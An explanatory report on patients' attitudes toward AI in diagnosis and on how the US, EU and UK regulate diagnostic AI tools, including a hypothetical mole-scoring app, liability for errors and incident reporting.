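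Cancer patients have similar preferences. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies with 2,114 patients. In the nine studies that compared AI alone, a doctor alone and a doctor using AI, most patients preferred a doctor using AI. Patients' trust often depended on whether their doctor endorsed the tool. Fewer than 5% of the patients had cancer that had spread, so the review provides little evidence about people with the most advanced disease.

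### When AI advises the doctor

Patients seem to care how a doctor uses AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 people. Each participant imagined being the patient in four eye consultations, including an emergency and a screening visit. In some versions the doctor used no AI, in others the AI highlighted features of the retinal images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

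In the first experiment, average trust in the decision on a 7-point scale was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features, and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor gave an opinion before looking at the AI's output.

| What the AI did | Doctor saw the AI's output alongside the images | Doctor gave an opinion first |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 5.51 | 5.54 |
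| Also suggested a diagnosis | 4.87 | 5.35 |

Without AI, trust averaged 5.17. When the doctor saw everything at once, a suggested diagnosis reduced trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor gave an opinion first, the gap was 0.19 points, which could be due to chance. Assuming groups of similar size, the published statistics imply a drop in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second. These are moderate effects, and average trust stayed above the middle of the scale in every group.

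Many participants worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI, which helps explain the results. One wanted the doctor to "not be primed by the AI's suggestion". The worry is sensible, because wrong advice often misleads clinicians. A clinic that has doctors commit to a view before seeing the AI's, as AI Consult does for the diagnosis, may therefore gain some trust as well as a more independent check.

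The type of AI had a weaker effect on people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice. In the first experiment, it made no clear difference. In the second, when the doctor saw everything at once, willingness was 5.38 with a suggested diagnosis and 5.89 with highlighting. All four stories ended with a worrying finding, so most people may have wanted treatment regardless. The participants also averaged about 25 years old, much younger than most people with glaucoma.

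*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports a broader loss of trust in an American experiment. Chen and Cui showed 1,762 adults descriptions of a doctor. People trusted the doctor less, and were less inclined to seek care, if the description mentioned AI. In Germany, by contrast, highlighting didn't reduce trust. Perhaps people assume the worst when they hear only that a doctor "uses AI".

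### When software gives the explanation

*Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro et al., 2025) describes a two-hour session in the United States with 17 patients and family members. In small groups, they discussed five uses of AI and rated how comfortable they were with each.

| Use of AI | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Writing notes during a visit | 4.24 |
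| Spotting a slipped disc that the radiologist had missed, which the radiologist then confirms | 4.00 |
| Prompting a doctor to offer an HIV test | 3.94 |
| Answering questions about laboratory results in a patient portal | 3.68 |
| Telling a patient by video that they have diabetes, with no doctor present | 1.68 |

Participants wanted AI as a secondary tool that supports the clinician. They were more comfortable with it for routine matters, such as tests for diabetes or blood pressure, than for serious decisions. Although the video call scored low, several liked the idea of asking an AI later about something they had forgotten from the appointment. But one said of a brain tumour, "I don't want AI telling me that."

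Many participants doubted that AI could show empathy, but Hilbers and colleagues describe a small study in which cancer patients rated a chatbot's answers slightly higher than specialists' for empathy and clarity. People may like a written answer from software and still want a person to break bad news. The American scores are only a rough guide because they come from 17 participants, 11 of whom had a master's degree or higher.

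### Reading and clearing mammograms

Women in several countries accept AI as a second reader but are more reluctant to let it clear people on its own. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* summarises surveys in which Norwegian women preferred one radiologist plus AI, and Dutch and Italian women wanted a radiologist to read first and AI second. British women were least supportive of using AI for triage. Serbian women mostly wanted radiologists to work without any AI. By contrast, *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* reports that women in Sweden strongly supported even fully autonomous reading, though they still placed the most trust in doctors and AI working together.

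These surveys don't show how much women would give up for the arrangement they prefer. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, studied this with 802 Australians aged 40 to 74. Each participant repeatedly chose between two imaginary screening programmes that differed in the AI's role, its accuracy, its owner, the wait for results and other features.

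Participants preferred two specialists with access to AI. They would accept AI in place of one specialist if results came 10 days sooner. For them to accept AI clearing women at very low risk, results would have to come 21 days sooner, which is impossible because the usual wait is two weeks. The published weights imply that they would accept this if the AI were more accurate, for example if it outperformed 99% of radiologists instead of about 70%.

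On average, participants objected more strongly to a foreign company profiting from the AI than to AI clearing low-risk women. But they were deeply divided, with about 40% caring mainly about accuracy and 42% strongly against AI.

Women with symptoms may be at least as cautious. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports a 2024 survey of 1,534 patients at a breast clinic. 61% agreed to have both a radiologist and AI read their mammogram, while 66.9% objected to AI reading it alone. 66.1% said they would prefer a radiologist even if the AI were more accurate.

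### Home use and the popularity of chatbots

*Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics* (Jutzi, Krieghoff-Henning and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 298 people in Germany about AI both at the doctor's and at home. About half of them had had melanoma. They answered between November 2019 and January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared.

If AI could distinguish melanomas from harmless moles well, 94% of respondents would support its use as a doctor's assistant, but only 41% would accept it as a stand-alone system at the doctor's. Nearly half wanted the doctor and the AI to judge each mole independently, with a biopsy if either was concerned, while a third preferred the doctor to take the AI's result into account. Independent judgement without arbitration would lead to more false alarms, as with double reading of mammograms.

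More people (56%) would consider using AI at home than would accept it without a doctor at the clinic, even though they have less protection at home. A phone app gives them an extra check between appointments, whereas a stand-alone system at the clinic replaces the doctor they expected to see.

The same distinction may explain why chatbots are popular for health questions even though most hospital patients want doctors to decide. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight hasn't chosen it over a doctor, because no doctor was available. Heavy chatbot use is therefore weak evidence that people would accept AI in place of a doctor they could see.

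### What people say and what they do

Most survey respondents were judging a description of a tool they had not used, and their answers had no effect on their own care. A person who rejects AI in a questionnaire might accept it if the alternative were a three-month wait.

*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine* describes an experiment in which Longoni and colleagues offered participants a real service, a free diagnosis of stress. 40% enrolled when a human would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same. This suggests that the reluctance people express in surveys partly reflects how they would act.

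Convenience can outweigh that reluctance, as it did for the young people in the ACCESS trial who could have an AI eye examination during a diabetes appointment. Pearce and colleagues also note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in breast screening. Staying in a trial doesn't prove that a woman approves of the AI, since many people accept whatever a clinic normally does. The number of women who opt out of AI reading in the British EDITH trial should still be a better guide to behaviour than another questionnaire.

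### Should preference decide a tool's role?

The practical argument for following patients' preferences is strongest in screening, because screening helps only people who attend. Pearce and colleagues predicted that introducing AI against women's preferences could reduce participation by up to 22%. The AI strategy in the AITIC trial found 15.2% more cancers. If 22% fewer women attended, a programme with that gain would find about 10% fewer cancers than before (1.152 × 0.78 = 0.90). A fall in attendance of about 13% would cancel the gain. However, the 22% is the top of a range based on hypothetical choices, and the calculation assumes that the women who stay away have an average risk of cancer.

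Patients' preferences also matter in principle, because patients live with the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. They may reasonably value things besides accuracy, such as having someone to question, so the women who would choose a radiologist over a more accurate AI aren't necessarily confused.

Some preferences depend on mistaken or missing information. Only 21% of participants in Pearce and colleagues' study knew that two radiologists already read each mammogram. People who want a doctor to check the AI may also overestimate how well that check works. Patients' satisfaction is not a reliable sign of good care either. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to go elsewhere.

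Meeting one patient's preference can also leave others worse off. If radiologists have to read every low-risk mammogram, women with symptoms may wait longer, and if a specialist has to examine every eye, some people may get no examination.

Preferences also shift with the details of a visit, which a single survey question can miss. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, and FDA approval added 11.1 points. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI that matched one added 19.1 points and AI that beat a specialist added 32.5.

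Improving the AI's performance from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's was worth 13.4 points, somewhat less than having a clinician present. But approval and better performance together were worth more than a clinician's presence, if the effects add up. Many people might accept a visit without a clinician if they had good evidence that the AI worked. The rash was a fairly minor problem, though, and people may be less willing to accept such a visit for cancer.

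Patients' preferences are a good reason to let individuals refuse AI, but a weaker reason to deny everyone else a more accurate or more accessible service. Services could use clinical evidence to decide which arrangements are safe enough to offer, then let patients choose between them where staffing allows, as EDITH does. This choice would be harder to maintain in a permanent programme if so many women opted out of AI that the programme still needed nearly all its radiologists.

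### What to tell patients

Patients can refuse AI only if they know it is being used, and many want to know. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 31 of 42 participants said it was important for a clinician to explain how an AI result had led to a decision, and 28 said it was important to have a say in whether to use AI. Foresman and colleagues' participants wanted to hear about the use of AI before the appointment. They also wanted to know how accurate the tool was and whether it was the AI that had found a problem.

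The main objection to disclosure is that it could lead people to miss care that would have helped them, since Chen and Cui's results suggest that some might avoid a doctor because she uses AI. But not telling patients takes the decision away from them, and they may trust the clinic even less if they find out later. They may also need the information to look after themselves. A woman who feels a lump a month after a clear mammogram might delay seeing a doctor if she wrongly believes that two radiologists read the scan.

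Whatever the law requires, a clinic can't usefully explain every piece of software it runs. A general notice is probably enough for a program that only changes the order in which radiologists read scans. If no clinician looked at a patient's images, the service should say so plainly in the all-clear letter and explain how to ask for a human reading if it offers one. In a consultation, the doctor can say what the AI suggested and whether she agrees.

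Schaffernak and colleagues' results suggest that patients will find a doctor's use of AI more reassuring if she gives her own opinion first. She could say, "I think this is glaucoma, and I'm going to check that with the software." That would be misleading if she had already seen the software's answer.

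## Regulation and legal responsibility for each role

The maker of an AI tool may need legal permission to sell it for a particular role, even if patients would accept it in that role. Regulators judge a device by its intended use, so the same software can face very different rules when that use changes.

Suppose a company makes a tool that analyses a close-up photograph of a mole and returns a skin cancer score. The company could sell the tool to dermatologists deciding whether to take a biopsy, or to GPs who want a second reading of a mole they already suspect. It could also sell the tool to clinics for autonomous triage, where patients are referred to a dermatologist based on the score alone, or to the public as a phone app.

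| Intended use | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a dermatologist | Class II (medium risk), with proof that dermatologists do better with the tool | At least class IIa, with independent assessment | British or EU marking, often in a lower class than in the EU |
| Second reader for a GP | Class II, for moles the GP already suspects | At least class IIa, with independent assessment | The same |
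| Autonomous triage | A new type of device that needs its own authorisation | Probably class III, the highest | The same, though the NHS also looks to NICE for advice |
| Consumer app | A new type of device that needs its own authorisation | At least class IIa, and higher if the app gives a diagnosis | The same as for a clinician's tool |

### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA regulates it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, sets out the four conditions:

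- The software doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a sensor.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
- It is intended to let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

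Software must meet all four conditions. The last one explains much of the logic behind them. A doctor who can check the reasons for a suggestion can treat it like advice from a textbook, but one who can't has to trust the software, so someone else needs to have tested it first.

The FDA therefore wants makers to tell clinicians in plain language what information the software used, how it was developed and tested, and what information was missing for the patient. The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review this information, and automation bias gets worse under pressure. For example, it doesn't intend to regulate software that uses blood pressure, smoking and a blood test to estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

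Software that analyzes images fails the first condition, however well it explains its results. A doctor knows what a potassium level of 4.0 means, but she can't easily retrace how a classifier turned a photograph into a score. Software that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings may be exempt from regulation, but it becomes a device if it also analyzes the scan.

Patient-facing software fails the third condition, since the exemption covers only advice to professionals. This makes sense if the exemption depends on expert review, because most patients can't judge whether a recommendation follows from the evidence. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk patient software.

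Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions that weren't in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The 2026 version is more lenient toward software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual.

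### Where LLMs fit

An LLM that reads a doctor's notes and suggests possible diagnoses could meet the first three conditions. The fourth is harder to meet because, although an LLM can write a convincing reason for its answer, its maker may struggle to describe the data behind the model or show how well it performs on similar patients.

The FDA treats software as a medical device if it detects stroke or sepsis from a patient's record and alerts a clinician. A tool like AI Consult, if used in a US clinic, could therefore need authorisation for its red alerts about emergencies, even if its routine comments didn't.

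The exemption also depends on what the maker intends. A product can qualify because clinicians are able to review the reasons for its output, even if busy clinicians seldom do.

In October 2023, the FDA's public list of AI devices carried a notice that none of them used an LLM. That notice may be out of date in 2026, so a hospital should look up any product that claims authorisation. A product that is exempt from authorisation can be legal without appearing on the list, but the FDA hasn't checked its accuracy. In the EU, an LLM-based assistant for doctors called Prof. Valmed received a class IIb certificate in 2025.

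### The mole tool in the United States

The mole tool can't use the exemption in any of its four roles, because it analyses an image. Its easiest route to market is now as a tool that advises dermatologists. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an FDA order in the Federal Register, moved such tools from class III to class II on 24 April 2026. A maker no longer needs full premarket approval, but must show that its tool is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

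The maker must also show that dermatologists classify lesions more accurately with the tool than without it. The tool alone must detect at least 90% of the cancers most likely to spread, unless the maker can justify a lower figure. Tests must cover different ages, skin types and parts of the body.

Most members of the FDA's advisory panel wanted more evidence from real use before any change. The FDA replied that it had enough, partly because dermatologists use these tools only for extra information on lesions that already look suspicious. It added a requirement for monitoring after sale, which it can waive if the evidence from before sale is strong enough.

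The GP version has a different regulatory precedent in DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a lesion and analyses what scatters back. In January 2024 the FDA authorised it for doctors who aren't dermatologists to use as a second reader on lesions they already suspect, but not for screening. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics republishes, DermaSensor had 95.5% sensitivity and 20.7% specificity in its main study of 1,579 lesions. In one reader study, primary care doctors' sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4% when they used it.

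A specificity of 20.7% means that the device flags about four in five harmless lesions. The FDA accepted a similar figure during development because it considered finding cancers more important than avoiding extra referrals. That is easier to defend when a doctor has already picked out the lesion. If people at home used such a tool on 1,000 moles, 30 of them cancerous, it would flag 29 of the cancers and about 769 harmless moles. (Specificity might be higher on ordinary moles, since the study included only suspicious ones.)

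Neither category covers autonomous triage or use by the public. The FDA says it would need more data for triage and general screening, and its panel wanted higher accuracy from any tool that works alone. New types of device start in class III, but a maker can ask the FDA to create a lower-risk category, as the maker of IDx-DR did.

Calling the phone app a wellness product wouldn't exempt it from device regulation. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the statutory exclusion covers software for a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA extended its lenient policy to wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure. But the results must be for wellness only and must not replace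 an authorised device, so a skin cancer score doesn't qualify.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption for advice that clinicians can review. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess all such software before it is sold.

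A missed melanoma can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 might put every version of the mole tool in class III. Under official EU guidance, the class also depends on how much the decision relies on the software. The tool can therefore be in a lower class when a dermatologist weighs its output with other findings than when its result settles the diagnosis.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that a notified body must assess. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

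This duty doesn't require a clinician to review every case, because the Act adjusts it to the system's risk, autonomy and setting. A clinic could probably use the mole tool for autonomous triage if trained staff monitored it and could suspend it. The duty is harder to apply to the phone app. The Act's duties for users don't cover private use, so the only person overseeing each result would have no training and no duty to check it.

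The EU has postponed these requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July, with new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, including triage of emergency patients, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation still applies during the delay, so diagnostic software remains regulated.

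### The United Kingdom: new plans, old rules

Great Britain's medical device rules date from 2002 and follow older EU directives, which put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class. Manufacturers can often declare these products compliant themselves. Great Britain also accepts many devices with EU marking, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules.

In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to use, said that NHS services could use an autonomous skin assessment tool called DERM for three years while they collect more evidence. DERM assesses lesions in adults whom a GP has referred urgently for suspected skin cancer, and it can discharge some of these patients without a dermatologist's review. NICE noted that there was little evidence on DERM's accuracy in people with black or brown skin.

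NICE has advised a conditional trial of one tool, DERM, at one point in care. This advice does not support phone apps that people use before seeing a clinician. A GP has already examined the patients DERM assesses, and the NHS can trace those who are discharged.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, set up a national commission to propose new rules. Alastair Denniston, an investigator in the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, chaired it. Of the 761 people and organisations that answered the commission's call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't represent clinicians or the public.

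Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 and that the government accepted all of them on 6 October. The recommendations place less emphasis on a single approval and more on monitoring products throughout their life. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, explained why in Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*: "these products continue to change after the point of authorization."

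One proposal is an "L plate" for new AI, named after the sign on a learner driver's car. Clinicians would first use the product under close supervision. The autonomous mole tool could start this way, with a dermatologist checking every patient it marked for discharge. Another proposal is for the regulator to approve a plan for changes in advance, which Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* compares to existing FDA practice. The company could then retrain its tool within agreed limits without a new application each time.

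According to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, the commission also wants clearer rules on which low-risk decision support and wellbeing tools aren't medical devices, and wants regulation of multi-purpose products to focus on their medical functions. Patients could gain a right to know when AI is involved in their care. None of this is law yet, and Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that the acceptance brings no immediate legal changes.

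### Should consumer chatbots need approval?

A phone app that only checks moles needs authorisation, but a general chatbot may answer a question about the same mole without it, because the requirement depends on what the maker says the product is for. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis.

Supporters of leaving chatbots outside device law point out that people have always been free to read medical books and search the web. A regulator also can't test every question a chatbot might receive, and the maker would probably replace the model before testing finished. If approval took a year, people could be left with a worse model or no help. The Oxford results also weaken the claim that chatbots are more dangerous than the web searches they replace.

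Opponents reply that a chatbot, unlike a book, applies information to one person's symptoms and may tell that person to wait, as a triage nurse does. A disclaimer doesn't change how people use the answer. The current rules also encourage companies to be vague, since a company that tests its app for one disease and says so faces more regulation than one that offers to discuss any disease without promising anything.

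The argument about books is persuasive for general information, such as what eczema is or how a drug works, but much weaker for advice on whether a particular person needs an ambulance. A regulator could leave general information alone and require makers to test the advice about urgency on a fixed set of emergencies before each major update. The commission's idea of regulating by function is consistent with this approach, but the boundary would be hard to enforce because a chatbot can move from one kind of answer to the other within a sentence.

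### Who is liable when the AI is wrong

Suppose the mole tool gives a low score to a melanoma, the GP doesn't refer the patient, and the cancer spreads. The patient would have to sue a person or an organisation rather than the AI, which has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales, as Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* notes.

When a clinician has followed an AI tool, courts in England and the United States broadly ask whether the clinician met the standard expected of a competent one. A low risk score from the tool wouldn't excuse a GP who ignored a mole that was plainly growing and bleeding. She would have a better defence if the mole looked harmless and she had used the tool as its label instructed.

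If the tool had flagged the melanoma and the clinician had dismissed the warning, she wouldn't automatically be negligent, since good clinicians have to reject false alarms. But the score would be in the record, and a lawyer could ask why she ignored it. That prospect may lead clinicians to accept alarms even when they have good reason to disagree. A short note of what she saw would help the patient's next doctor and her own defence.

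As an employer, a hospital or clinic is usually liable for its staff's negligence. It may also be at fault itself if it used the GP version for autonomous triage, failed to train its staff or ignored signs that the tool was missing cancers. In autonomous triage, no clinician judges the individual case, so a claim would probably focus on the clinic and the maker.

A single missed diagnosis doesn't prove that the maker sold a defective product. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when it works exactly as its label states. The patient would also need to show something like a fault in an update or a missing warning about the tool's accuracy on darker skin. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It is less clear whether Britain's 1987 product liability law covers software on its own.

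In the United States, liability also depends on how a device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing device generally lack this protection. By moving dermatologists' skin tools to class II, the FDA may have made them easier to sell but also made it easier to bring lawsuits over them.

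**The maker of a home tool** can't rely entirely on a disclaimer. In the UK, for instance, a company can't use contract terms to exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. But the user would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that the answer fell below a reasonable standard, and that a better answer would have changed the outcome. The user may not have saved the conversation, may have left out a symptom, or might have delayed seeking care whatever the tool said. Few people could afford to bring such a case against a large company, so perhaps no one would compensate the user.

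Clinicians and companies are also uncertain about these questions. According to Mondaq, between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group that answered the UK commission's call for evidence said the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. The commission recommends that makers and healthcare providers divide their responsibilities by contract. A contract would help them settle who pays, but the patient isn't a party to it and may still have to work out whom to sue.

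### What incident reports can and can't reveal

In the United States, device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. The UK's Yellow Card scheme accepts reports from clinicians and patients. It already covers AI devices, but Mondaq reports that many clinicians don't know this. Respondents to the commission also supported a national reporting system for AI incidents, according to techUK.

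All these systems depend on someone suspecting that the software contributed to the harm. They also don't record how often people used the tool, so ten reports could mean that the product is dangerous or only that many people use it.

A clinician who notices an absurd AI suggestion during a consultation can easily report it, but if she follows a wrong suggestion that seems plausible, the result looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Software that falls under the American exemption isn't a device, so its maker has no duty to file device reports. The Nairobi investigators could link red alerts to two deaths only because the system had stored the alerts, and clinics elsewhere would need similar logs to do the same.

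Errors in explanations are harder to trace. If a patient misses a repeat scan because a summary left it out, the clinic may record only that the patient didn't attend. To find the omission, staff would have to compare the summary with the original report, which they can do only if somebody kept both.

When AI is the second reader, the service can record every disagreement between it and the radiologist and check it against the patient's later diagnosis. This won't reveal cancers that both missed. In autonomous screening, some misses are expected, so a report of one missed cancer is little evidence of how well the system performs. Checking its results against a cancer registry is more informative.

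When a patient consults a chatbot at home, the hospital that later treats them doesn't see the conversation, and the chatbot's maker doesn't learn the outcome. Emergency departments could help connect the two by asking patients who arrive late whether they had consulted a chatbot and what it told them. These reports would still miss people who died at home. They would also make chatbots look worse in one respect, because nobody files an incident report when a chatbot sends a patient to hospital in time.
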